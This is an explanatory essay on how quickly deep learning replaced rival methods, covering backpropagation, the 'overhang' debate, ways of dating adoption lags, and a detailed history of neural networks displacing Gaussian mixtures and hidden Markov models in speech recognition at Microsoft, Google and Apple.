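# How Fast Deep Learning Replaced Rival Methods in Speech, Vision, Translation and Games

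## What was replaced, and how to date a takeover

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks with many layers of simple units. A computer sets the strengths of the connections between the units by working through examples. Between about 2009 and 2017, deep learning displaced the established methods in speech recognition, image recognition, machine translation and the game of Go. Few people had expected this. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, three of the method's pioneers, recall in a 2015 review that by the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks, and specialists in vision and speech ignored them. It is hard to establish how quickly those specialists changed their minds, because a field can switch methods in its contests, journals and products at quite different times.

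### Learned features and designed ones

Each unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products to get a total z, and applies a simple function to z. One common function returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a score for each of the labels house, car, person and pet. Before training, the weights are random, so the scores are useless.

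Training starts from a large collection of examples with known answers. For each one the program computes the scores and then a single number, E, for the distance between those scores and the correct ones. It then needs to know, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower E. Backpropagation is the procedure that finds this out, and it is an application of the chain rule from school calculus. It begins at the last layer, where the effect of each unit on E is easy to calculate, and works backwards. If unit j has output yⱼ and feeds several units k in the next layer, whose totals are zₖ, then

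∂E/∂yⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ · ∂E/∂zₖ

In words, the effect of unit j on the error is the sum of the effects of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. Every term on the right comes from the layer above, so one backward sweep gives the slope of E for every weight in the network. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers E, then repeats the process with the next handful of examples until E stops falling. A final test on examples outside the training set shows whether the network has learned anything general.

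Older image programs also learned from examples, but only in their last step. Experts first wrote a feature extractor, code that turned raw pixels into a list of measurements, and a simple learned classifier then sorted images by a weighted sum of those measurements. LeCun and colleagues explain that the first stage was necessary because two photographs of a Samoyed, a white wolf-like dog, in different poses and places can differ in almost every pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background look nearly identical. A weighted sum of raw pixels cannot group the two dogs together and separate them from the wolf. Experts had to devise measurements that differed between dog and wolf but stayed the same when the pose changed, which took years of specialist skill. A deep network learns such measurements itself, starting with edges in the early layers, then arrangements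 of edges, then parts of objects.

Speech recognition and translation had already moved some way from hand-written rules before deep learning. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, traces the change to an IBM group under Fred Jelinek, which in the 1970s stopped trying to encode the rules of English and instead estimated probabilities from large amounts of text. By 1984 its system could transcribe a vocabulary of five thousand words, with a mainframe working overnight on each sentence, and in the late 1980s IBM applied the statistical approach to translation. The methods that neural networks later displaced descended from this work. The standard speech recogniser, the GMM-HMM, used a hidden Markov model for the sequence of sounds and mixtures of Gaussian curves to score each slice of audio. Phrase-based translation combined translations of short word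 sequences learned from parallel text. In these two fields, neural networks replaced one data-driven method with another and removed the division of the task into separate parts designed by researchers. Go programs chose moves by tree search, exploring possible continuations of the game, and neural networks came to guide that search but did not replace it.

### What was in place by 2012

Several groups independently discovered backpropagation, the oldest ingredient, in the 1970s and 1980s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. It did well on small problems. Haigh relates that a Bell Labs system for recognising handwritten digits went into NCR's commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. But results on larger images were disappointing, and many researchers concluded that deep networks were too hard to train because they expected the weights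 to get stuck in poor local minima, settings that no small change could improve. LeCun and colleagues report that large networks rarely have this problem and reach solutions of similar quality wherever they start. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton gave a better explanation for the disappointing results in a prologue to the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, writing that the networks of the 1980s had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation."

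The computation came from GPUs, graphics chips that do many simple calculations at once, and backpropagation breaks up easily into such calculations. Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform for running ordinary programs on its graphics chips, in late 2006 and released it in 2007. Demand was low. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years.

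The labelled data came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, who set out in 2007 to collect pictures of every common kind of object. Li's group estimated that students would need more than 18 years to label the images, but workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, finished in two years. ImageNet appeared in 2009 with 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, and the paper was presented in a conference poster session. Li turned part of the collection into an annual contest. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, a standard classifier of the period, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result.

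Krizhevsky's network, AlexNet, won the third contest, in 2012, by a wide margin. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small learned filters across the whole image, and LeCun had been building those since the late 1980s. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy remarks in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* that LeCun would have recognised both the architecture and the training algorithm in 1989. AlexNet differed in size, with 60 million weights compared with 60,000 in a network that LeCun described in 1998. Krizhevsky trained it in five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

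### The overhang claim

The revival of deep learning relied on cheap chips that few programmers wanted, a little-noticed dataset and a training method from the 1980s. Some therefore claim that it released an overhang, meaning that computing power, data and ideas had accumulated without being fully used, and capability jumped once somebody combined them. The pseudonymous essayist gwern proposes a mechanism in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*. While computers are weak and datasets small, programs with built-in expert knowledge beat general learning methods. The general methods therefore attract little money and few researchers. They go on looking useless even as hardware gets cheaper, because finding the right techniques takes many failed experiments, which nobody will fund without an earlier success. The deadlock breaks when a single GPU is enough to set records. Gwern argues that if researchers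 had known the techniques from the start, capability would have risen gradually from the 1980s.

"Overhang" also has narrower uses. The research group AI Impacts, in *Hardware overhang* (2018), applied it to a future in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before anyone has written the software. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes something closer to what happened in 2012, when new algorithms used existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* found so many competing senses that it recommended defining the term every time or dropping it. Much of the current interest comes from the dispute over whether pausing AI development would lead to a dangerous burst of catch-up progress. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, examined this worry against the record of other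 technologies, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats it mathematically.

How long deep learning's potential had gone unused by 2012 depends on which ingredient one looks at. Backpropagation had been famous for 26 years, programmable GPUs had been around for five, and ImageNet for three. If a network like AlexNet needed all three, nobody could have built it much before 2010, so its potential had not gone unused for long. In that case, the revival seems to have come from the arrival of the last necessary ingredient rather than from a long build-up of unused potential.

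Figures for computing power fit either account. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the number of calculations used to train more than a hundred milestone systems. The total doubled about every 21 months up to 2010, roughly the pace at which chips improved, and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. Researchers must therefore have increased their use of hardware much faster than hardware improved, as one would expect if they were drawing on computing power that had gone unused. But bigger budgets would produce the same curve, and Sevilla and colleagues saw no sudden jump where the two trends meet. Their estimate for the early period also rests on only 19 systems.

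GPUs and backpropagation were as available to people working on translation or Go as to people working on photographs. If these shared tools were what mattered, one convincing demonstration should have led the other fields to switch soon afterward, with delays about as long as it takes to read a paper, buy the cards and retrain a team. Long or uneven delays would suggest that each field still lacked something of its own, perhaps a dataset or a new kind of network, and that the shared tools mattered less than they seem to in hindsight. Fast spread would be weaker evidence than slow spread, since a rush of money and talent can speed up a field even without tools that were already available.

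### Five dates and the gaps between them

A takeover can be dated at five points. The *first competitive result* is when a neural network roughly matches the best rival method on a test that the field recognises. The *decisive result* is when a network wins by a margin that specialists cannot attribute to tuning. The *majority date* is when most entrants to the field's main contest, or most of its new papers, use neural networks. *First deployment* is when a product first runs on the new method, and *full replacement* is when its makers retire the old one. An *adoption lag* is the time between any two of these dates, and it is hard to interpret unless both are given.

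Speech recognition shows how much the choice of dating method matters. Most of the dates below come from *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton.

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow win on a small standard test, 2009 | Win on large-vocabulary speech, 2010 | About 1 year |
| Narrow win on a small standard test, 2009 | Google's voice search on Android, 2012 | About 3 years |
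| Networks on special hardware match the best rivals, early 1990s | Google's voice search on Android, 2012 | About 20 years |
| Google's voice search on Android, 2012 | Recognisers without a hidden Markov model, late 2014 at the earliest | At least 2 years |

The dates in the first and third rows are both correct, but the first row suggests that deep learning took over speech quickly and the third suggests that it did so slowly. The difference depends largely on whether the networks of the early 1990s count as a first competitive result. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, those networks matched the best methods of their day, but this took what the lecture calls "heroic efforts" with unusual processors, and few groups could have done the same.

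The last row raises a different problem, which is deciding what counts as the old method. The 2012 networks replaced the Gaussian mixtures that scored slices of audio but kept the hidden Markov model. Baidu's Deep Speech did without the hidden Markov model too, which was still unusual enough for Communications of the ACM to remark on when comparing the system with the best commercial products of late 2014. Google could therefore have finished replacing the GMM half of the GMM-HMM while the HMM half stayed in use for years.

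The dates do not always fall in the expected order. Neural networks were reading cheques in 1996, so first deployment in this narrow part of image recognition came more than fifteen years before the majority date for the whole field.

### Why 2012 is only a convenient start

Sevilla and colleagues start the deep learning era in 2010 rather than with AlexNet in 2012, where most accounts begin, and their reasons are good. By 2010, other groups had built networks about as deep as AlexNet, and researchers had trained convolutional networks on GPUs as early as 2006. A Swiss team led by Dan Cireşan had also beaten every conventional entry in a traffic-sign recognition contest before AlexNet. Speech researchers changed their minds sometime between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won anything. The choice of start date hardly affects Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of growth in training compute,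 which doubles every 5.6 months if the era starts in 2010 and every 5.7 months if it starts in 2012. It matters much more for adoption lags, where two years can be most of the total.

Translation and Go came later than speech and image recognition. In May 2015 LeCun and colleagues reported that deep learning had beaten records in speech and image recognition, but had only "extremely promising results" in translation. AlphaGo, the program that brought deep networks to the top of Go, dates from late 2015. Measuring every field from 2012 therefore gives speech a negative lag and makes Go look slow, even though there was no strong Go network to react to until 2014. It is fairer to measure each field from its own first competitive result and to treat the distance from 2012 as a separate question about how news travels between fields.

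### What the evidence can bear

Contests give the firmest dates because everyone faces the same hidden test, the organisers publish the scores, and anyone can count how many entrants used each method. But contest results cover only the methods that people entered. No team entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest until its third year, so we can't tell from the 2010 and 2011 results how well one would have done.

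Paper counts are the natural evidence for a majority date, but reviewers can distort them. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading computer vision conference once rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. When reviewers reason this way, published papers understate how many people are trying the new method, and the count can jump when reviewers change their minds, even if laboratories adopted the method earlier.

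Participants' memories fill some of the gaps. Bengio and colleagues write that after 2012 the vision community "rapidly abandoned" hand-engineered approaches, which is probably right, but they were on the winning side and give no figures. Li, who had no stake in neural networks, is a more disinterested witness to opinion in the field before 2012. Li's first reaction to the 2012 results was disbelief, since most people in the field considered neural networks obsolete.

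Takeovers in products are the hardest to date. Sevilla and colleagues note that far less information exists about closed commercial systems than about published research. Companies also announce launches much more readily than retirements. An old speech recogniser may keep serving some languages or customers for years after its successor launches, then be retired without an announcement. First deployment can therefore usually be dated to the month, but full replacement often only to a range, from the last evidence that the old system was in use to the first statement that it had gone.

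## Speech recognition: from a laboratory test in 2009 to phones in 2012

Speech recognition switched to deep learning before image recognition, translation or Go. In December 2009 researchers from Toronto reported that a deep network had narrowly beaten the best recognisers on a small laboratory test. By August 2012 Google was using deep networks for the voice functions of its newest Android phones. The switch was fast partly because engineers could replace a single component of a working recogniser and keep the rest.

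### The GMM-HMM recogniser

A speech recogniser tries to find the most probable sentence for a given recording. If O is the recorded audio and W a candidate string of words, then by Bayes' rule the best W is the one that maximises

p(O | W) · p(W)

The language model supplies p(W), the probability that someone would say the words W, estimated from a large body of text. The acoustic model supplies p(O | W), the probability that those words would produce the sound O. *Acoustic Modeling and Deep Learning* (Vanhoucke, 2013), a set of slides by a former technical lead of Google's speech-quality research, illustrates the several steps between sound and words with a toy recogniser that handles only "call mom" and "call dad".

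The recogniser cuts the audio into overlapping 25-millisecond slices called frames, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. It reduces each frame to a few dozen numbers that describe which frequencies are strong. A dictionary spells every word in phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, so "dad" becomes d-ae-d. Each phoneme has states, which are smaller units for its onset, steady middle and end. A phoneme's sound depends on its neighbours, so the system keeps separate states for different contexts, and a full recogniser has between 1,000 and 10,000 of them.

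The hidden Markov model deals with time. It is a chain of states with a probability for each move from one state to the next, including the move of staying put, so that a slow speaker and a fast one can pass through the same chain. If xₜ is the frame at time t and sₜ the state assigned to it, a path through the states has the score

Πₜ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) · p(xₜ | sₜ)

A search program called the decoder combines these scores with the dictionary and the language model to find the best path. It moves through the audio frame by frame and keeps only the best way of reaching each state, so it doesn't have to list every possible path.

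The one quantity still missing is p(x | s), which measures how well a frame x fits a state s. The Gaussian mixture model supplied it:

p(x | s) = Σₘ cₘ · N(x; μₘ, σₘ²)

Each N is a bell curve in many dimensions, with its own centre μₘ and spread σₘ², and the weights cₘ add up to one. A vowel that men and women pronounce differently can have a separate curve for each pronunciation. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint article by researchers at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, describes a recogniser for telephone conversations that uses 9,304 states, 40 curves per state and 39 measurements per frame. Each curve needs 39 centres, 39 spreads and a weight, so the recogniser has 29.4 million of these parameters.

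Engineers had good reasons to use these mixtures. Training splits easily across a cluster of ordinary computers, and according to Vanhoucke's slides, it takes a few days for 50 million parameters and a billion frames. Recognition needs little computation because the decoder evaluates the curves only for the states it is currently considering. Speech groups had also developed many methods for adapting the curves to an individual voice.

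Mixtures of bell curves describe some kinds of data inefficiently. Hinton and colleagues give the example of points lying close to the surface of a sphere, which a suitable model can describe with a few parameters but a mixture of simple bell curves needs a very large number to cover. Speech is probably similar, since the mouth and throat have only a few moving parts. A mixture also assumes that a single curve generated each frame, so it cannot efficiently represent two things happening at once. To limit computation, engineers used simple curves that work well only when the measurements are roughly independent, so mixtures gained little from seeing several neighbouring frames together.

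### A network in place of the mixtures

The hybrid recogniser keeps the hidden Markov model, the dictionary, the language model and the decoder. A neural network takes over the scoring. It reads a window of frames, typically eleven, and has one output for every state. The last layer turns its totals z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(s | x) = exp(zₛ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

This is the reverse of what the decoder needs. The network gives the probability of a state given the sound, and the decoder expects the probability of the sound given a state. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

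p(x | s) = p(s | x) · p(x) / p(s)

Here p(s), the prior, is the share of training frames that belong to state s, found by counting. The program divides each network output by this prior. It ignores p(x), which is unknown, because p(x) is the same for every state at a given moment and so cannot affect which path scores highest.

Suppose silence fills 20% of the training frames and one slice of one vowel fills 0.1%. For one frame, the network gives silence a probability of 0.40 and the vowel slice 0.10. Dividing these by the labels' shares of the training frames, called priors, gives 2 for silence and 100 for the vowel, so the vowel fits the sound fifty times better. The network gave silence a higher probability largely because silence is common, which the hidden Markov model and language model already take into account. Hinton and colleagues report that the division hardly matters on some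 tasks but can be important when a label such as silence dominates the data. On Google's voice-input task, the engineers also had to smooth the priors to get good performance.

Training the network requires the correct state for every frame, a slice of speech a hundredth of a second long, and people could not label speech that finely. The old recogniser, a GMM-HMM, supplied the labels. Given a recording and its transcript, it can work out the most probable state for each frame, a procedure called forced alignment. Google's existing system labelled about 5,870 hours of audio this way, roughly two billion frames. A better GMM-HMM produced better labels and, in Microsoft's experiments, a more accurate network.

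A company with a good GMM-HMM therefore already had most of what it needed. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, point out that using the old system's context-dependent states as the network's outputs leaves the decoding algorithm largely unchanged. The company could put the new scores into the old decoder, compare error rates on the usual test recordings, and go back to the mixtures if the results were disappointing.

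At first, hybrids were too slow for live use because a network uses nearly all its weights on every frame. One took 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech. Storing the weights in eight bits and using fast fixed-point instructions on an ordinary processor cut that to 0.21 seconds with no loss of accuracy, and a GPU cut it to 0.066. Training was harder to speed up because the method adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, which makes the work hard to divide among many machines. Hinton and colleagues considered this the biggest disadvantage of deep networks in 2012.

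### Why earlier hybrids had lost

The hybrid was about twenty years old by then. Around 1990, researchers had trained networks with a single hidden layer to predict the states of a hidden Markov model, but the gains were too small for the networks to replace the mixtures. Dong Yu, a Microsoft researcher, gives another reason in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (Chang, 2011), an article on Microsoft's research site. Speech groups had learned to train mixtures discriminatively, first fitting them to describe each sound and then adjusting them to tell sounds apart. The improved mixtures overtook the networks on large vocabularies.

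After that, neural networks mainly supplied extra inputs to Gaussian mixtures. Vanhoucke's slides list six neural approaches to speech from 1989 to 2000 and only a question mark for the next decade.

### Toronto, Redmond and Beijing

The revival began on TIMIT, a collection of English sentences read aloud that is small enough for researchers to test many variations with little computation. Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton at Toronto trained networks with up to eight hidden layers of a few thousand units each. They presented the result in December 2009 at a workshop in Whistler, Canada, which Hinton organised with Yu and Li Deng of Microsoft.

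According to Vanhoucke's slides, Deng reviewed the Toronto paper without believing a word and asked for tables showing which sounds the network confused with which. Deng also had a rival system, a model of how the vocal tract moves from sound to sound, which was then the best single recogniser on the same test. The network was only slightly better, Deng and colleagues write, but Microsoft found that the two systems made very different mistakes, which made the network seem worth pursuing.

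In figures that Hinton and colleagues later collected, an eight-layer network got 20.7% of phones wrong on TIMIT's core test of 192 sentences, against 21.7% for the best GMM-HMM. The network's advantage depended on its inputs. With the standard measurements designed for Gaussian mixtures, a deep network got 22.4% wrong, worse than the best mixture system. It pulled ahead when the researchers fed it the energy in each frequency band, data too correlated for the mixtures to use well. It did so despite predicting plain phoneme states, while the best mixture system used the richer context-dependent ones. This first competitive result, dated December 2009, would not have persuaded a product team, since gains on TIMIT often fail to carry over to large vocabularies and noisy recordings.

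In the summers of 2010 and 2011, the Toronto students Dahl, Mohamed and Navdeep Jaitly took the method to internships at Microsoft, IBM and Google. Dahl arrived at Microsoft's laboratory in Redmond in June 2010 and worked on recordings from Bing's mobile voice search, which were full of street noise, accents and half-finished phrases. After discussions with colleagues, Yu proposed having the network predict the old recogniser's context-dependent states directly. Frank Seide of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory recalls that people commonly assumed a network could not handle hundreds or thousands of these states. Trained on 24 hours of speech, a network with five hidden layers and 761 output states got 69.6% of sentences right, against 63.8% for a strong GMM-HMM. In *Deep Speech Recognition*, a set of slides that includes a history of the Microsoft work, Deng (2013) dates this success to August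 2010, two months after Dahl arrived.

In October 2010 Yu presented the work at the Beijing laboratory. Seide heard the talk and joined the project. He and Gang Li, an engineer there, set out to test the method on Switchboard, a public collection of telephone conversations between strangers. Outsiders could not check results on Bing's private recordings, but every serious speech group had results on Switchboard. Its training set also had 309 hours of audio, more than ten times what Dahl had used.

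Training took about 20 days, and Seide kept testing the network as it improved slightly every few hours. The team had hoped for a relative gain of 16 to 20%, as on voice search. Instead, the word error rate on the main test fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. The Microsoft group had the result by March 2011, and Seide, Li and Yu presented it that August in Florence as *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*.

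Because the team changed one thing at a time, the experiment also shows where the improvement came from.

| Scoring model on Switchboard | Parameters, millions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, 309 hours | 29.4 | 27.4% |
| Network, one hidden layer, single frames | 43.6 | 29.4% |
| Same, plus five neighbouring frames on each side | 45.1 | 25.7% |
| Network, seven hidden layers | 45.1 | 19.6% |
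| Same, with frames relabelled by a better aligner | 45.1 | 18.6% |
| Same, with the smallest weights removed | 15.2 | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours, speaker adaptation, several passes | 102.4 | 18.6% |

A shallow network given single frames made more errors than the mixture system. Adding the neighbouring frames cut the error by 3.7 points, and arranging the same number of weights in seven layers cut it by another 6.1. The advance looks smaller against the last row, where a mixture system matches the network by using nearly seven times as much audio and processing each recording several times. A slide deck from Microsoft Research (2013) describes a decade without improvement before deep networks cut the error from about 23% to under 15%. The lower figure is impressive, but the 23% is close to the error of a mixture system trained on 309 hours of audio, and the larger mixture system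 had already reached 17.1% on one Switchboard test.

August 2011 is still the best date for the decisive result in speech recognition, although people inside Microsoft knew of it five months earlier. The test was public, the baseline was strong, and the margin was far larger than a speech group could expect from tuning.

### Large gains and small ones

Hinton and colleagues compare the hybrid with Gaussian mixtures on five large-vocabulary tasks, all with the same division of labour between network and decoder.

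| Task | Training audio | GMM-HMM error | Hybrid error | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone calls | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 hours | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| English broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

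The Google Voice Input comparison gave the old method an advantage, because its mixtures were trained on far more than the network's 5,870 hours of speech. The network, with four hidden layers of 2,560 units and 7,969 output states, still had a lower error, even though Google pretrained and fine-tuned it for little more than one pass each through the data. Combining the two systems lowered the error slightly further, to 11.8%.

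The relative gain on YouTube was smaller, possibly in part because of the network's size. The output layer for the YouTube recogniser's 17,552 states used most of the computation, so Google's team shrank most of the hidden layers to 1,000 units. YouTube speech can also be about anything, so the language model helps less than it does with search queries.

Speaker adaptation probably explains more of the pattern. The old recogniser already adapted to each voice on YouTube and broadcast news, the two tasks with the smallest gains, but not on Switchboard and Google Voice Input, where the gains were largest. Deep networks seem to learn much of what adaptation supplied. In results collected in Vanhoucke's slides, adaptation cut errors by up to 32% in networks with fewer than 10 million weights, but by only 5% in one with 60 million.

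If so, the method helped most where adaptation was impossible. Adapting to a speaker takes time and a fairly long sample of their speech, but someone asking a phone for a restaurant speaks for only a few seconds. Voice search was also the application that companies most wanted to improve in 2011.

### The pretraining that turned out to be optional

The Toronto recipe included generative pretraining, a step its inventors thought essential. Hinton had proposed it in 2006 as a way around two problems. Networks with many layers were hard to train from random starting weights because the error signal could become very large or very small as it passed back through them, and a big network could memorise quirks of a small training set.

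It builds the network one layer at a time, without using any labels. Each layer learns to model the patterns in the layer below. The building block is the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has visible units v for the data and hidden units h for the features, with connections only between the two groups. For units that are either on or off, each combination of values has an energy

E(v, h) = −Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

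where a and b are the units' own biases, and a combination becomes more probable as its energy falls. To train it, the program sets the visible units to a real example, works out the hidden units, uses them to reconstruct the example, and works out the hidden units again. Then it changes each weight by

Δwᵢⱼ = ε (⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction)

The angle brackets stand for averages and ε for a small step size. The rule strengthens connections between units that are active together for real speech and weakens those between units that are active together in the reconstruction. Once the first layer is trained, its hidden values become the data for the second, and so on for each higher layer. Finally, the researcher adds an output layer with one unit per state and trains the whole stack on labelled frames with backpropagation.

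On TIMIT, pretraining improved every network with more than one hidden layer. A six-layer network got 22.4% of phones wrong with pretraining and 23.4% without. Pretraining helped less as labelled speech became plentiful. On Switchboard, it reduced word error by less than one point, and by even less in networks with five or more layers. The Bing team found that adding 24 hours of unlabelled audio to the pretraining raised sentence accuracy only from 69.6% to 69.8%, while adding the same 24 hours with labels raised it to 71.7%.

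By 2013 Deng and colleagues had concluded that, with a lot of labelled data, pretraining mostly gives the starting weights a sensible scale, so that the error signal neither explodes nor fades, and that researchers can instead choose the scale of the random weights themselves. They explain that this took so long to find out because training, even on GPUs, was too slow for the experiments that would have shown which parts of the recipe mattered. Pretraining remained useful for languages with little transcribed speech.

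Pretraining, the newest idea in the recipe, mattered mainly because it encouraged people to try a method whose potential had gone unused. Vanhoucke calls it the spark but says it has proved essentially irrelevant. Hinton, in remarks reproduced in Deng's slides, credits it with helping to overcome the old belief that deep networks could not be trained.

Backpropagation was old too, and the Switchboard recordings dated from the 1990s. The main constraint was computing power. Vanhoucke estimates that Google's first experiment, in the summer of 2011, would have taken a year on an ordinary processor. Programmable GPUs had been on sale only since 2007, so speech groups could have done this work perhaps three years sooner, but hardly ten.

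### Into products, counted in months

During a three-month internship at Google in 2011, Jaitly cut the voice-search error by about 10% relative to the existing system. The team made larger gains as it improved the network.

Microsoft was the first to announce a product. On 14 June 2012, *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* (Knies, 2012) reported that the company was updating MAVIS, a service that makes audio and video recordings searchable, with the Florence algorithm. Microsoft described it as the first deep-network recogniser in any commercial product. It reduced errors by 10 to 20%, well short of the 33% reduction on Switchboard. Knies describes the strongest older systems as speaker-adaptive, and adaptation may explain the difference here as well. The new recogniser also used about 30% less processing time, because it did not need several passes through each file to adapt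 to the voices.

Google followed on 6 August 2012, when *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (Vanhoucke, 2012) announced that people speaking to a phone with Jelly Bean, the newest version of Android, were probably talking to a neural network, and that the research behind it had cut errors by more than 20%. In February 2013 Gizmodo reported that errors had fallen by 25% and that Google split each request among eight machines in its data centres. Because recognition ran on Google's servers, phones did not need the computing power to run the network themselves.

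Whether Google or Microsoft came first depends on what counts as a product. In his 2013 slides, Vanhoucke calls Android the first user-facing system, which is fair if an indexing service for organisations does not count. *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015) dates the arrival of recurrent networks, a more advanced type with memory, in Android's recogniser to May 2012. That date can hardly be right, because Vanhoucke described recurrent networks in June 2013 as only on the verge of a comeback. If May 2012 is instead when Android got its first deep network, Google was about a month ahead of Microsoft.

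| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Whistler workshop, December 2009 | Win on Bing voice search, August 2010 | 8 months |
| Whistler workshop, December 2009 | Switchboard paper, August 2011 | 20 months |
| Switchboard paper, August 2011 | MAVIS, June 2012 | 10 months |
| Switchboard paper, August 2011 | Google's Android announcement, August 2012 | 12 months |
| Whistler workshop, December 2009 | MAVIS, June 2012 | 30 months |

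Deng (2016), in *Seven Years of Deep Speech Recognition Revolution*, writes that companies deployed the technology within only 18 months of the workshop. That would mean by June 2011, a year before the MAVIS announcement and two months before the Switchboard paper. Eighteen months is much closer to the time it took to succeed in the laboratory than to the time it took to release products.

Both launches came before AlexNet's win that autumn. The speech groups were following one another's lead, connected mainly by three students from a single laboratory.

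The date by which most of the field had switched is harder to fix, because nobody seems to have counted papers. Slides by Yann LeCun and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, which Deng's 2013 talk reproduces, describe deep learning as the hottest topic in speech recognition for the previous two years, with projects at all the major academic and industrial groups. Deng lists Microsoft, Google, Baidu, the Chinese speech company iFlytek and a joint entry for Apple, Nuance and IBM as users of the technology for voice search. These accounts come from enthusiasts, and a group with a deep learning project had not necessarily switched. Still, the accounts suggest that most leading groups had moved by 2012 or early 2013, one to two years after the decisive result.

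### The stragglers

Apple's Siri, launched in 2011, adopted neural networks nearly two years after Android. According to Business Insider's *Apple completely changed how Siri works and almost nobody noticed*, it switched on 30 July 2014 for users in the United States and on 15 August worldwide. Apple did not publicise the change until 2016, when its executives described it to the journalist Steven Levy. Eddy Cue, the senior vice president in charge of Apple's internet services, said the improvement was so large that staff repeated the test in case somebody had misplaced a decimal point. Siri kept some of the older techniques, including hidden Markov models, according to 9to5Mac's *Steven Levy goes in-depth with Apple execs on machine learning*.

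Apple switched Siri's users to a completely different scoring method, and the press took two years to find out. Anyone who used announcements from 2014 or 2015 to date the spread of deep learning would have wrongly counted Siri as still using the older method.

Google Voice, a telephone service that turns voicemail into text, took longer still. It had used Gaussian mixtures since its launch in 2009 and kept them after Google's main recogniser had dropped them. Google announced the replacement in the summer of 2015, three years after Android switched. Ignorance of the new method cannot explain the delay, because Google had helped to prove that it worked.

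Beaufays describes how the team rebuilt both the acoustic model and the language model from real voicemails, which differ in sound from search queries and in wording from published text. Google asked users to donate their messages and promised that no person would listen to them. Most of the donated audio had no human transcripts, so the engineers had the recogniser transcribe the messages, retrained it on the results and repeated the cycle. At one point the recogniser began to skip whole stretches of speech as if they were noise, and retraining it on its own output made the problem worse. The error rate eventually fell to about half that of the old system. This improvement had been possible for some time, but the people and data needed to achieve it came later to a minor product.

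### Removing the hidden Markov model

Speech recognisers kept the hidden Markov model after dropping Gaussian mixtures, but in 2013 slides Vanhoucke already called it a very weak description of speech and asked whether to "back-propagate through everything". An end-to-end recogniser does this with one network that learns to turn sound into text, without separately built parts for timing, pronunciation and vocabulary.

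The main obstacle was the training labels. A hybrid needs a state for every frame, which it gets from a hidden Markov model. Connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, removes the need. The network may output a sound or a "blank" at each frame, and a simple rule merges repeats and then deletes the blanks, so that k-k-blank-ao-ao-l and blank-k-ao-blank-l-l both become k-ao-l. Training raises the total probability of all the frame-by-frame sequences π that reduce to the correct answer ℓ:

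p(ℓ | x) = Σ_{π→ℓ} Πₜ p(πₜ | x)

Recurrent networks can be trained without anyone marking where one sound stops and the next begins. In July 2015, Sak, Senior and colleagues at Google reported that networks trained this way could match hidden Markov systems built on the same type of network. They also gave first results for a network that output whole words.

That September, Google put CTC models into voice search and Android dictation (Sak, Senior and colleagues, *Google voice search*, 2015). In training, the networks had learned to delay their output by about 300 milliseconds, because waiting for more audio let them predict sounds more accurately. The team had to train this delay out of them before the launch. The product still needed other components to turn sounds into words. *Neural Speech Recognizer* (2016), also from Google, described a single network that output words without search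 or decoding. Because it read each recording both forwards and backwards, it suited stored audio better than live speech.

Companies had little to gain in accuracy by rushing to replace hidden Markov models. In October 2016, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that professional transcribers had a word error rate of 5.9% on a standard Switchboard test, and that Microsoft's newest system, which still used hidden Markov models, had reached the same level. The 2011 network had scored 16.1% on that test. Also in 2016, researchers at Google found that a conventional hybrid, slowed to one prediction every 40 milliseconds, made 3% fewer errors on voice search than a CTC model.

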